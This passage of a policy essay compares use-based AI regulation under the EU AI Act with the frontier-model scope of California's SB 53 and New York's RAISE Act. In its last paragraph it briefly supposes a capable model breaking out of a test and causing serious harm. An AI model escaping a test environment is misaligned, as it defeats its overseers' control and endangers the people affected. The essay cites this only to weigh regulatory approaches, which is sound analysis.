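The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The list includes many systems used in education, employment, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, as DLA Piper describes. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore count as high-risk, while a far more capable model that plans holidays does not. The Act puts duties on both the providers who develop AI systems and the deployers who use them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

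These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

A list of uses suits the positional account because the law then regulates systems by the decisions they affect. The weakness of this approach is that lawmakers must identify the important positions in advance. The Act's list does not include research funding or public procurement, so it would probably not cover the foundation's evaluator or a system that did Diella's planned job in an EU country.

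California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define their scope by the model and its developer. Both cover developers of frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking California's law.

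The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the act's focus on catastrophic harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with most state AI laws, which concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the act does not regulate deployers as a separate class.

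This approach makes sense if the main danger is what a very capable system might do wherever it operates. A model that broke out of a test could cause serious harm before any organisation had given it a role, and a list of uses might not cover it. The EU's AI Act recognises this danger too, with separate rules for general-purpose models. But if the foundation bought an evaluator built on a small model, neither state's frontier law would apply to it, however many applicants it rejected. If the evaluator used a frontier model, the developer would have to manage the risk of catastrophe, but cautious applicants could still lose out.
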